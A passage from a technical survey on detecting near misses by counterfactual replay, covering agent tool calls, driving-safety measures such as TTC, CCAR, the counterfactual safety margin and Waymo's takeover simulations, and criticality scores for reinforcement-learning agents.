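The problem is worse for an agent that operates software through tool calls, which are commands it sends to other programs. Deleting the folder "backup" instead of "backup_old" changes the command by only four characters, but it may turn a routine action into a disaster. Asking a person before deleting anything is the mildest option, yet it differs from both commands by a whole sentence.

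One way to decide which alternatives are "close" is to use the agent's own probabilities, so that an alternative is close if the agent could easily have chosen it. Suppose the agent would delete the old folder with probability 0.90, ask first with probability 0.07 and delete the live backup with probability 0.03. The near-miss probability for that step is 3%, and nobody has to judge how similar the folder names are.

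### The closest alternative and the most plausible one

The smallest harmful change may be one that nobody would make. For example, a driving program issues many steering commands a second, and the smallest change to them that would cause a crash might be a pattern of tiny alternating corrections that no driver or fault would produce.

The same problem came up earlier in work on explaining the decisions of classifiers. In Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, the closest counterfactual is the input x′ that minimises

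loss(h(x′), y′) + C · θ(x′, x),

where x is the original input, h is the classifier, y′ is the output wanted, θ penalises distance from x, and C sets how much distance matters. Such an x′ can look like an adversarial example, an input with changes too small for a person to notice that still flip the output. The plausible counterfactual minimises the same expression, but x′ has to belong to a set of plausible inputs. Kuhl and colleagues used the data that had trained the model as that set.

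In one study, 100 novices played a game in which they chose plants to feed imaginary aliens and regularly saw which choice would have worked better. Those who saw the closest counterfactuals learned more than those who saw plausible ones, contrary to what the researchers expected, although the two groups described the experience in much the same way. The researchers suggest that people find an alternative plausible when it resembles what they actually did.

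That result concerns teaching beginners, whereas a detector has to avoid raising alarms about actions that would never occur, so some test of plausibility is useful. But a filter based only on past behaviour would also remove mistakes that nobody has made yet, which may be the ones worth finding. The near-miss probability keeps unusual alternatives in the sum but gives them little weight.

### Similar worlds and interventions

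"Closest" has an older meaning in philosophy, where it applies to whole worlds. On David Lewis's account, a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which its first half is true. Critics replied with an example about President Nixon and a button that launches nuclear missiles. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true, but Lewis's account appears to make it false, because a world in which he presses the button and the signal fails is much more like ours than one destroyed by nuclear war.

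The objection applies equally to near-miss detection. A drive in which the driver brakes 0.2 s later but the tyres happen to grip better, preventing a crash, is more like the recorded drive than one that ends in a crash. A detector that picked the most similar drive overall would therefore choose the harmless one and find hardly any near misses.

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied with a stricter ranking of similarity. The first priority is to avoid large violations of the laws of nature, the second is to keep history exactly the same for as long as possible, and the third is to avoid small violations. Approximate resemblance afterwards counts for little or nothing. In the most similar world where Nixon presses the button, history matches ours until shortly beforehand, when a small local violation of law makes him press it. Everything after that follows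 the laws. Pearl's intervention gives the same result without requiring anyone to judge how similar two worlds are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two approaches as separate families. It points out that similarity analyses began as studies of the logic of counterfactuals, and that attempts to use them to settle particular cases have met intense criticism. One difficulty concerns chance. Suppose somebody bet on tails and the coin landed heads. Would they have won if they had bet on heads? We could hold fixed either the coin's result or the fact that they lost, and Lewis's ranking gives neither much weight. In an SCM, the coin has its own chance factor, which the bet doesn't affect, so the coin still lands heads and they would have won.

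In Pearl's framework, an intervention do(A = b) does not specify which b to try, so a detector can still favor actions close to the one taken. It must not, however, favor consequences close to the ones that followed.

### Whether anyone reacts

Changing an action changes the situation in which everyone acts next. The conclusion that the first car would have crashed after a delay of 1.0 s assumes that the driver only brakes, but a real driver might also swerve. A reactive replay lets the agents respond to the change, while a non-reactive replay makes them repeat their recorded actions.

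*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) formally defines both versions. Let Y be the outcome and τ the recorded episode. The total counterfactual effect of an alternative action b is E[Y(b) | τ] − Y(τ), the expected outcome after b minus the recorded outcome, with all agents free to respond. The state-specific effect is the same difference with all later actions fixed to the recorded ones. Both definitions infer the chance factors from the episode, so the two effects differ only in whether agents can respond.

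In the main example, an AI system recommends treatments for a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override it. The treatment failed, but if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given a different treatment, the patient would have had an 82% chance of a good outcome. About 45.6% of the effect of this change would have come through what the clinician and the AI did afterwards, and the rest through the change in the patient's condition.

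A non-reactive replay might not have shown the remaining 54.4%, because the parts can depend on each other. Suppose a driver who brakes 0.1 s late still stops in time, and a swerve after prompt braking is also harmless, but late braking makes the driver panic and swerve, and the two together put the car into a lorry. The non-reactive replay, which contains only the late braking, ends safely. So does a replay of the original braking with the swerve added, because the crash requires both changes. Triantafyllou and colleagues handle this by measuring the second part in runs where the agents already respond as they would have after b. In one of their tests, in which a language model directed two simulated robots, the effect through the agents and the non-reactive effect did not add up to the total.

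The reactive replay is the right way to work out what would have happened if the model of the agents is good. With a poor model, it can show rescues that wouldn't have happened, such as a driver always swerving in time. Running the non-reactive replay as well helps to expose this. If the car crashes in the non-reactive replay but not in the reactive one, its safety depended on somebody's response, and a reviewer should ask how reliable that response is. The sepsis figures also depend on noise monotonicity, an assumption about how the chance factors act that the records can't confirm. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice.

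### Whether luck stays fixed or changes

All the figures so far for the first car are calculated for a dry road, because abduction showed that the road was dry. The analyst can instead keep the action fixed and resample the road surface. The road then has its original 10% chance of being wet, which gives a 10% chance of a collision.

This reveals careless but lucky decisions, such as reading a message for three seconds on an empty road. If a pedestrian steps onto that stretch about once an hour, the chance that it happens during those three seconds is 1 in 1,200. Most drives have some risk of this kind, so the figure should be compared with the risk for a more careful driver on the same draws. An attentive driver would stop for many of those pedestrians. In the wet-road example, prompt braking wouldn't have helped much, since the car would have stopped in time only with a delay under 0.33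 s. A lower speed would have helped more. At 13.2 m/s (48 km/h), with the same delay of 0.8 s, the car stops in time on either surface.

The analyst can also vary the road and the delay together. If the delay has a standard deviation of 0.1 s, this gives a chance of collision of about 19%. That is a fair forecast for the next such approach, but it combines the risk from small changes in delay with the risk from the weather's effect on the road. The two risks call for different remedies, so reporting them separately is more useful.

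The result also depends on which chance factors the analyst redraws. If the driver could see that the road was dry and would have slowed down on a wet one, an analyst who replays the drive on a wet road at the same speed blames the driver for a risk they never took. A sensible rule is to redraw only what the agent could not have known when it acted, and to let the agent respond to the rest.

Gajcin and Dusparic score an alternative sequence of actions on two measures. Validity is whether the sequence avoids the failure under exactly the recorded chance events. Stochastic uncertainty, despite its name, is the probability that the sequence avoids the failure when the chance events are drawn again. In their farming example, a plant dies during a sunny spell. Watering it more on the first day is a valid alternative if it would have saved the plant in that same weather. The stochastic uncertainty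 of this alternative is the share of simulated weather sequences in which the extra water saves the plant.

### Finding the nearest harmful alternative

When only one quantity varies, such as the delay, a detector can find the margin by repeatedly halving the interval between a safe value and an unsafe one. Suppose a delay of 0.8 s is safe and 1.0 s is not. The detector tries 0.9 s, which is safe, then 0.95 s, which is not, then 0.925 s, which is safe. Eight such runs locate the threshold to within a thousandth of a second.

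Halving assumes that if one delay is harmful, every longer delay is harmful too. That is true for a stationary obstacle, but if a cyclist is crossing the road, a car that arrives half a second later may hit the cyclist and one that arrives three seconds later may pass behind. A detector that tried only a three-second delay would miss the collision, so it has to start with short delays and increase them in small steps.

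The number of possible sequences of discrete actions grows quickly with the number of steps. In the motorway simulator that Gajcin and Dusparic used, the car has five possible actions at each step, and they looked back over five steps, which gives 3,125 sequences. Of these, 20 differ from the recorded sequence in one step and 160 in two. A detector could check those 180 in order of distance, and the first harmful one would give the margin with certainty. Their farming simulator has ten steps with eleven possible actions at each, either harvesting or giving one of ten amounts of water. That gives about 26 billion sequences, so a search has to be selective.

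ACTER uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that handles several objectives at once. The objectives here are proximity, sparsity, recency and success when chance events are redrawn, and validity is a hard requirement. The algorithm starts with copies of the recorded sequence in which some actions have been altered at random. In each generation it selects, recombines and mutates sequences, then ranks the offspring together with their parents. A sequence is dominated if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The algorithm keeps the undominated sequences first, then those dominated only by these, and so on until the population is full. Among equally ranked sequences, it prefers those unlike the others. On the motorway, it finds an average of 2.36 different repairs per crash.

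The motorway agent crashed in 247 of 1,000 runs, and ACTER found a valid alternative for 89% of those crashes. The best of five simpler methods, each of which changed one action at a moment that looked important, found one for 53%. On the farm, where the plant died in 62 of 2,000 runs, ACTER found an alternative every time, and the best simpler method did so in 92% of cases. When the random events were redrawn, ACTER's motorway alternatives still worked 85% of the time, against at most 76% for the other methods. Gajcin and Dusparic write that ACTER was also the most robust on the farm, but their table gives a robustness score of 0.0 for every method that found an alternative there. Taken at face value, that score means none of the farm alternatives would have worked in different weather.

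ACTER's alternatives did not teach people much. Sixty participants saw either the alternatives or only the actions that needed changing. In new crashes, the two groups identified the right action about equally often (42.6% with the alternatives and 42.2% without) and found a working correction in 17.0% and 18.5% of cases, but the group that had seen the alternatives was more confident.

When actions vary continuously, one can also train a second policy to generate the alternatives. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) describes one that adjusts insulin doses for simulated patients or the thrust of a simulated lunar lander. Its reward rises with a better outcome and falls with distance from the recorded actions. The second policy found improvements in "over 50–80%" of test cases. Users can also fix some actions, such as the insulin dose whenever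 blood glucose falls below a set level. The paper behind the post, *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports that the version without such constraints performed best overall.

### Necessary and sufficient parts of a failure

A search can also change the scene and keep the driver's policy fixed. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, ask which obstacles were responsible when a simulated car crashed on a track full of them. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal from the full track changes the outcome. A set is minimal if none of its obstacles is superfluous.

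The sufficient and necessary sets can differ. In one of their crashes, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore does not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 can take its place. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, though those two on their own would not have caused it. The sufficient set is needed to reproduce a failure and the necessary set to prevent it.

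To find a necessary set, their algorithm first simulates random removals of obstacles, 50 in the main experiments. An obstacle gets a responsibility score of 1/n if the smallest removal that included it and changed the outcome has n obstacles. The algorithm then removes obstacles in order of their scores until the outcome changes, and puts back any that didn't need to be removed. In all 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, this took fewer simulations than trying every set in order of size. The number of simulations fell from 447 to 97 in one case, but only from 340 to 324 in another.

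Yaacov and colleagues then searched for the nearest safe scene by moving only the obstacles in the necessary sets. With 400 simulations per crash, they found closer safe scenes in almost every setting than random search or DeCaF, an earlier method that learns a model of the system's behaviour from past runs. On the simpler simulator, though, random search also found a safe scene every time.

Their test for a changed outcome records which obstacle the car hit, so avoiding obstacle 6 but crashing into obstacle 9 counts as a different outcome. This suits the study of one particular failure, but it can't show that a scene is safe.

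### From success to failure

These methods all start from a failure and look for a success, whereas a near-miss detector does the opposite. Reversing the requirement in the program takes one line of code, but it changes how hard the search is and what its result means.

Safe scenes were so common around the simpler simulator's crashes that random search always found one. Harmful alternatives are likely to be rarer around a harmless episode of a competent agent. If ACTER started from such an episode, every sequence in its first population might be harmless, and a yes-or-no test for harm would not distinguish the sequences that came closest to it. Favoring sequences with a smaller gap would guide the search long before it found a collision.

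An empty result is also easier to misread in a search for harm than in a search for a repair. Someone who finds no repair knows that the problem is still there, but someone whose detector finds no harmful alternative will be tempted to call the episode safe, even though the search may have missed one. A harmful alternative at distance 0.2 s proves that the margin is at most 0.2 s. Proving that the margin is larger than a given distance requires a complete search out to that distance.

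ACTER's preference for robust results also needs reconsidering for near-miss detection. A repair should work in many circumstances, so it makes sense to test it by resampling the random events. A harmful alternative, however, only has to cause harm in the circumstances that actually held. A search that favoured alternatives harmful in almost any circumstances would tend to select gross errors, such as driving at full speed into the obstacle, and miss the small delay that would have caused harm on this particular road.

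In the work on obstacles, the search is sure to end because an empty track has nothing to hit. The reversed search, which starts from a safe drive, has no such guarantee. Removing obstacles will often leave the drive safe, and adding enough of them will make any drive a crash. The reversed search is more informative when it removes protections. For the tank that nearly exploded, a reviewer would remove the relief valve, the alarm and the operator who happened to walk past, one at a time and then in pairs. If removing the operator alone leads to an explosion, safety that day depended on the operator happening to walk past.

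## Replaying driving episodes in a simulator

Driving is well suited to these searches because test vehicles record the road users around them many times a second, and engineers understand tyres and brakes well enough to simulate them. However, the most common ways of scoring near misses on the road use recorded positions and speeds, rather than a replay, to calculate how close two road users came to colliding.

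### Time to collision

The best known of these proximity measures is the time to collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speeds. For a follower at speed w, driving a gap g behind a leader at speed u,

TTC = g / (w − u) if w > u, and infinite otherwise.

An obstacle counts as a leader with speed zero. When the first car in the opening example began to brake, it was 18 m from the obstacle at 15 m/s, so its TTC was 1.2 s. This fell to 0.74 s during braking before rising again. The second car's TTC never went below 2.2 s, so TTC distinguishes the two drives even though both are logged as "no collision".

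The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is (w − u)² / 2g, the minimum braking that would prevent a collision. The first car needed 6.25 m/s² when it began to brake, and could reach 7 m/s² on the dry road. Modified time to collision also accounts for acceleration. For crossing paths, engineers use post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving the crossing point and the other arriving there.

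TTC is also a what-if calculation, but it only covers the future in which nobody changes speed. If one car follows another 14 m behind and both are travelling at 12 m/s, TTC is infinite and DRAC is zero, whether the follower is easing off or accelerating into the gap. Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, measured how common this is in aerial recordings of 1,041 vehicles on an expressway in Nanjing. The follower was no faster than its leader in 51.2% of 745,540 car-following frames, where a frame is one vehicle at one instant.

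Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, use machine learning to adapt such scores to the traffic situation. They point out that some drives avoid contact only because other people respond well. But their method, FutureRisk, scores only what happened, and doesn't test what would have happened if someone had acted differently. To train it on near misses, they label a moment as critical if either road user brakes or swerves harder than in 95% of comparable moments. This rule misses the driver who was reading a message on the empty road, because nobody braked. The threshold is also a percentile of each dataset, so about one moment in twenty exceeds it however gently people drive.

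### If the car ahead had braked

Laughter's own measure, counterfactual closing-acceleration risk (CCAR), replaces TTC's constant speeds with a specific event, in which the leader brakes hard now. The follower keeps its current acceleration α for a reaction time t_r and then brakes too. (If the follower is already slowing down, α is set at zero.) With the leader braking at b_L and the follower at b_F, the gap after τ seconds is

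g(τ) = g₀ + (distance covered by the leader) − (distance covered by the follower).

The smallest value of g(τ) is s_min. The risk score is 1 − s_min/g₀, limited to between 0 and 1. A counterfactual collision occurs if s_min is zero or less.

Laughter's central setting is a braking rate of 6 m/s² for both vehicles and a reaction time of 1 s. In the example with a 14 m gap, the leader brakes from 12 m/s and stops after 12² / 12 = 12 m. A follower at constant speed covers 12 m while reacting and 12 m while braking, which leaves a gap of 2 m. A follower accelerating at 1 m/s² covers 12.5 m while reacting, reaches 13 m/s and needs another 14.08 m to stop. This is 0.58 m more than the available distance, so it hits the leader at about 2.6 m/s. TTC is infinite in both cases.

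At this setting, 14.4% of the frames that count as safe under a TTC threshold of 1.25 s give a counterfactual collision. Raising the threshold to 4 s lowers the share only to 13.6%. The share depends much more on the assumed braking rates and reaction times. Across 27 combinations of these, it ranged from 0.3% to 66.4%, with a median near 15%.

The follower's acceleration also explains fewer of the counterfactual collisions than the measure's name suggests. If both cars have the same speed and brakes and the follower isn't accelerating, s_min is g₀ − w·t_r. The cars then collide whenever the follower is tailgating, with a gap shorter than the distance it covers in one reaction time. In the three lanes with the most counterfactual collisions, 19% to 23% of frames had one, but only 3.4% to 5.1% had one that depended on the follower's acceleration.

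To check the measure, Laughter copied simulated scenes, made the leader brake in the copy and let a simulated follower react. At gaps of 12 to 20 m and leader braking of 6 m/s², the collision rate rose from 22% to 60% as the follower's acceleration increased. Across 4,200 such copies, CCAR predicted contact in 16.5%, but the simulated follower made contact in 30.2% because it braked more gently than CCAR assumed. An earlier trial with the simulator's default driver produced no contacts because that driver keeps very large gaps, so the choice of driver model can remove every near miss from the results.

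CCAR measures exposure to a sudden stop without accounting for how likely that stop is. If every frame with a counterfactual collision counted as a near miss, traffic on this expressway would be in a near miss about a seventh of the time. The near-miss probability would be far lower, because lead vehicles rarely brake that hard. Laughter also notes that the recordings contain no crashes to test the scores against.

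### The counterfactual safety margin

CCAR covers a few seconds and one kind of event. In *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness*, Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023) replay whole episodes and make the other drivers behave progressively worse. They wanted to let insurers and regulators compare automated vehicles without waiting for accidents, and two of the researchers worked for the reinsurer Swiss Re.

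An episode e is a set of road users together with the path of each one over a period T. The replay starts from the first moment of e, and a policy then controls each road user. A single number λ, the intensity, sets how far the other drivers depart from normal behaviour, with values near zero giving back the original episode. C(e, λ) is the replayed episode, which can be random. The counterfactual safety margin is

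λ* = the smallest λ between 0 and λ_max for which P(collision in C(e, λ)) > ε.

The threshold ε excludes results that occur in only a few of the random runs. If no intensity up to λ_max is enough, the method records the margin only as greater than λ_max. A small margin means the vehicle depended on other people driving almost normally.

| Misbehaviour | What changes in the replay | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
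| Aggressiveness | the others drive more aggressively | a parameter of the driver model |
| Distraction | the others repeatedly stop receiving new observations, with 0.5 s of attention in between | length of each distraction |
| Illegal precedence | the others may ignore a stop sign or red light | probability of ignoring it |
| Impaired reflexes | the others see everything late | length of the delay |
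| Unseen | the others cannot see the vehicle until it is close | 1 / distance at which they see it |

The driver model is a version of the intelligent driver model (IDM), a standard formula for how drivers choose their speed and following distance. An analyst can simulate distraction, impaired reflexes and failure to see the vehicle by changing only the information the simulated driver receives. The same changes therefore work with any driver model, including a learned one whose workings nobody can inspect.

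The intensities are hard to compare because they measure different things, such as a distraction of 0.5 s and a 50% chance of running a red light. The scales can also be odd. For an unseen vehicle, an intensity of 1 means that other drivers notice it at 1 m and the maximum of 20 means 5 cm, so nearly the whole range describes drivers who effectively cannot see it. Converting each intensity to a probability would solve this, as with the delays and speeds of the first car. Zanardi and colleagues suggest estimating these probabilities from insurance claims and from the misbehaviour that automated vehicles record every day.

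They also report that the choice of ε hardly matters, because the chance of collision usually rises sharply at a certain intensity. That can't be true in general when the intensity is itself a probability. If one driver runs a red light with probability λ, and running it causes a collision with probability c, the chance of collision is λc. The margin is then ε/c, so doubling ε doubles the margin.

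### When the vehicle's policy is secret

A reactive replay requires the driving policy of the vehicle being examined, which the manufacturer may refuse to share. Zanardi and colleagues show that an outsider who has only the recorded episodes can still bound the margin.

The lower bound on the vehicle's margin assumes that it repeats its recorded path whatever the others do. The upper bound assumes that it takes the evasive action with the mildest result, chosen with advance knowledge of what will happen. Suppose the driver behind is distracted. If the vehicle repeats its path, the two collide once the distraction exceeds 0.6 s, but the best possible evasion would prevent a collision for distractions of up to 1.4 s. The vehicle's real margin is then between 0.6 s and 1.4 s.

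The lower bound assumes that reacting is at least as good as doing nothing. This usually holds, but braking for a car that cuts in may cause a rear-end collision. The upper bound is difficult to compute because it requires finding the best path among many moving road users. It also needs a limit on how early the evasion may begin. Without one, the researchers note, the best answer could be never to have taken that road, so they tie the evasion to the collision in the non-reactive replay. Their published results cover only vehicles with known policies, so it remains unclear how wide the bounds are in practice.

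### What the tests showed

The tests used public traffic scenarios from the CommonRoad collection. The researchers first simulated an ordinary drive to create each episode, with one vehicle recording what its simulated laser could detect, and then replayed the episode with misbehaving drivers. They used no logs from real vehicles. With a real log, the analyst would first have to find driver models that reproduce the recorded traffic, which is one of the main difficulties. The tests avoided it because the same driver models produced both the episode and the replay.

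Across 100 episodes, the chance of collision rose on average with the intensity of the disturbance, which it must do for the definition to be meaningful. In some episodes, though, a smaller disturbance caused a collision and a very large one did not, so a binary search could settle on the wrong threshold, as with the cyclist crossing the road.

The researchers next ran the same driver on 100 fast and 100 slow episodes, divided at an average initial speed of 12 m/s. To their surprise, the margin did not clearly differ between the two groups, but the simulated injuries were worse on the fast roads. They then compared a normal IDM driver on a fixed set of roads with one that saw everything 0.2 s late and one that ignored anything more than 10 m away. Both degraded drivers had smaller margins, but the severity of the collisions hardly changed. In these tests, the margin reflected the driver's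 quality and the severity reflected the road, so it makes sense to report both.

These checks show that the measure can rank a driver below a better version of itself, but not that a vehicle with a small margin will have more accidents. Showing that would require records of real driving and real crashes.

### Changing one road user

In Zanardi and colleagues' tests, all the other drivers in the scene have the same fault at once. In *CounterScene*, Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead look for the one road user whose behaviour keeps a recorded scene safe, and change only that user's behaviour. In one scene, a car on a side road waits while the recorded vehicle passes. In the altered version, the car pulls out and the recorded vehicle has to brake hard.

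They choose the road user with a danger score. For two vehicles whose paths cross, the score is

v_rel / (Δt + 0.5),

where v_rel is their relative speed and Δt is the difference in seconds between their arrivals at the crossing point. A waiting car with a relative speed of 15 m/s and an arrival difference of 1 s scores 10. Another with 18 m/s and 4 s scores 4, so CounterScene would change the waiting car. For one vehicle behind another, the score is the closing speed divided by the smallest distance between them.

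A diffusion model then generates the new scene. It starts with random paths and removes the noise in 100 steps, until the paths look like real traffic. During these steps, CounterScene steers the chosen road user towards the crossing point and shrinks the difference in arrival times. The model generates the other road users' movements as usual, so they can react.

In simulations lasting 8 to 10 s, based on 100 scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset, CounterScene produced a collision in 22.7% of scenes, compared with 12.3% for CCDiff, an earlier method. Its paths were also about 10% closer than CCDiff's to the recorded ones. Because each method had 16 attempts per scene and the researchers kept only the most dangerous one, the 22.7% can't be used to estimate how many scenes were near misses.

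To test the choice of road user separately, the researchers kept the rest of the system unchanged. Their rule led to collisions in 11.0% of scenes, a random choice in 10.0%, choosing by distance in 9.5% and choosing by time to collision (TTC) in 8.0%. They emphasise that TTC did worse than a random choice, but with 100 scenes the difference is about two collisions. The effect on realism was larger. Forcing an uninvolved driver into a collision requires strange driving, and their rule kept the paths about 28% closer to the recording than the next best rule.

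Jing and colleagues select road users with a formula for proximity, although they call the selection causal. For one vehicle behind another, the score is almost exactly the inverse of TTC, so a follower that is no faster than the leader has no positive score, even if it is accelerating hard. They also choose a road user before testing whether that road user was keeping the scene safe. Changing each road user in turn and replaying the scene would test this directly, but would require more simulation.

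Much of the danger comes from timing. Removing the step that shrinks the difference in arrival times lowered the collision rate from 11.0% to 7.5%, the largest drop from removing any single component, and barely changed realism. In many of these scenes, the vehicles were safe because one reached the crossing point a little later than the other.

### Whose behaviour changes

CCAR, the counterfactual safety margin and CounterScene all mainly change what other people do. This is useful to an insurer, since a vehicle that leaves room for other people's mistakes will have fewer accidents, but less useful to an agent reviewing its own decisions. The first car in the opening example met only a stationary obstacle, which can't make mistakes. Its counterfactual safety margin would be greater than λ_max, although braking 0.13 s later would have caused a crash. The driver who was reading would get the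 same result, because these methods don't add pedestrians who weren't there.

A detector for the agent's own near misses has to vary the agent's action. *How unsafe was the scenario?* (2025) proposes a measure that comes closer to this. The measure places a reference vehicle on the path of the automated vehicle being tested and considers the different ways the reference vehicle could have continued from there. The result shows how near the tested vehicle came to a collision in time and space.

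### If the safety driver had not taken over

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has also used simulation to vary its own vehicle's course. During testing, a trained operator sat behind the wheel and could take over at any time. Some takeovers prevented collisions, which therefore don't appear in the logs. To identify them, Waymo simulated what its software would have done if the operator had left it in control.

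*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes a simulation that starts with the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration just before the operator took over. The software version from that day then drives on, using the recorded sensor data. A program checks whether the vehicle's simulated path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user. An overlap means only that a collision is possible, because the other road users were reacting to the operator's driving, not the software's.

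Suppose the software slows down for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and resumes the original speed, so the car behind has no reason to slow. If the software had stayed in control, its vehicle would have slowed. A non-reactive replay would show the car behind driving into it, although that driver would probably have braked. Wherever paths overlap in the replay, Waymo therefore replaces the recorded behaviour with a model of how people brake and swerve, and checks again for contact.

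The results cover 6.1 million miles with operators in the Phoenix area in 2019 and 65,000 miles without them up to September 2020. More than 99.9% of take-overs led to no simulated contact. The remaining simulations and the real contacts gave 47 events in total:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 14 | 2 |
| Angled collision between turning or crossing vehicles | 1 | 14 |
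| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touches the stopped vehicle | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Two of the simulated events had involved real contact, which would have been worse if the operator had not intervened. Schwall and colleagues expected no severe or life-threatening injuries in any of the 47 events. Nearly all of them involved a mistake or traffic violation by another road user.

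The two columns show different dangers. In the log of actual contacts, the main problem is other drivers running into the back of the vehicle. The simulations add 14 angled collisions, including the most severe event in the dataset, in which an oncoming car turns left across the vehicle's path. The columns probably differ because operators can brake for a car that pulls out ahead but can do little about one approaching from behind, so the actual contacts are mostly those that an operator could not prevent.

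These counts are out of date because they describe the software of 2019. They also include only cases in which the operator took over and contact would otherwise have occurred. They leave out, for example, a case in which the software passed a cyclist with a few centimetres to spare and the operator did nothing.

### How far to trust the simulated people

Schwall and colleagues write that such simulations cannot establish what would have happened, only what could have. Their model gives each person a single fixed response, so each simulated take-over either ends in a collision or doesn't. In reality, some of the simulated collisions might not have occurred, and some take-overs with harmless simulated results might have led to collisions if the other driver had been distracted at the wrong moment. Schwall and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities instead. They also simulate only the first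 impact, which leaves out any further damage caused by a car being pushed into another lane.

The head-on event shows how much a simulated outcome can depend on one assumption. Late at night, a car in the wrong lane was driving towards Waymo's vehicle. In the simulation, Waymo's vehicle brakes to a stop and the other car hits it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was severely impaired or tired and would have stayed on the same path. If that driver had swerved, there might have been no collision.

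Choosing when the replay should depart from the recording is also difficult. *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment* (Olleja, 2024) turned near-crashes into crashes by removing the driver's evasive braking and keeping the car at the same speed. If the replay departs too early, it loses its connection to the recorded event, and if it departs too late, some of the braking remains. A late start can also put the system under test in situations it would never have reached. For example, a car with adaptive cruise control might have slowed long before the last five seconds that crash records typically contain.

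Olleja compared the artificial crashes with reconstructions of real ones from a German database and found that the artificial crashes were very different and less severe. Part of the difference may come from the database, which includes only crashes in which somebody was injured. The replays may also have been right about those particular episodes, which might have ended in minor crashes. But Olleja advises against using such crashes in place of real ones when testing safety systems. The comparison doesn't address whether near misses predict crashes.

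Models of human reactions have their own errors. Olleja tested two models that UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, uses to represent a competent and careful driver. In near-crashes in which another car cut in, one model generally responded later than the human drivers had, and the other responded much earlier. A replay using the second model would show drivers avoiding collisions that real drivers would probably have had.

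A fixed reaction time, such as the 1 s in CCAR, is another simplification. Waymo (2022) argues that reaction time depends on how suddenly the situation departs from what the driver expected. People react quickly when the car ahead brakes abruptly and more slowly when a danger develops gradually. CCAR's leader always brakes abruptly, so 1 s may be too long for an attentive follower.

### Newer practice

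Waymo (2026) introduces ReD (Reference Driver), a model the company built with TU Delft, a Dutch university. Waymo says that ReD represents a careful and competent human, and that it uses the model to assess how well its own software avoids crashes. ReD is a benchmark for good driving, so designers of a near-miss detector shouldn't treat it as a model of the people who were actually on the road.

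The take-over method also doesn't work when nobody is behind the wheel to take over. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. To find near misses in those miles, a reviewer has to vary either the software's actions or those of other people.

Generative simulators make such changes easier to try. Waymo (2026) describes the Waymo World Model, a simulator that follows specific driving inputs, so engineers can check whether a vehicle that yielded could safely have driven on. This is a counterfactual about the vehicle's own action, and engineers could use the same control to make a recorded drive slightly worse. NVIDIA says that generative models can show the outcomes of new actions, such as turning right at a junction where the recorded car went straight, without the limits of a fixed reconstruction.

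The model must generate anything the cameras didn't capture. For a right turn, this may include the whole side street and anyone standing in it. If the car hits a pedestrian generated there, the collision shows that such an accident is plausible on streets like this one, but it shows that the recorded drive was a near miss only if something in the recording indicates that the pedestrian was there.

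## Reinforcement-learning agents in uncertain environments

A driving simulator can use equations for tyres and brakes that engineers have tested separately, but for many software agents there are only estimates of how often each action leads to each result. The standard way to represent these estimates in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state will be s′. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

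The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. Many agents already estimate Q to choose their actions, so a reviewer looking for dangerous moments can get these estimates with little extra work.

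### Scoring a moment by the cost of a mistake

In the video game Pong, a wrong move does no harm when the ball is far away, because the paddle has time to recover, but the same move loses the point when the ball is close. The Q values of the possible moves are nearly equal in the first case and far apart in the second. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), Huang and colleagues used the gap between the highest and the average Q value to score how critical a state was. A person also judged which states were critical, and the agreement between the person's judgments and the scores indicated how far to trust the agent.

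Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody knows how often scores of this kind are wrong, and that a gap between two numbers inside an agent doesn't tell a user how bad a mistake would be. They therefore define a quantity that one can measure. Let R be the discounted reward from time t onwards. The true criticality of time t is

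c(t, n) = E[R if the agent follows its policy] − E[R if its next n actions are random],

where the agent returns to its policy after the n random actions. The unit is whatever the environment pays out, such as points or hours of delay.

With |A| actions there are |A|^n sequences of n actions, so they estimate the second term by sampling sequences at random. They save the game at time t, play on many times with different random actions, and stop each run after h steps. If the effect on rewards doesn't drift over time, stopping there leaves out a share γ^h of the total. For γ = 0.99, setting h = 299 keeps that share below 5%.

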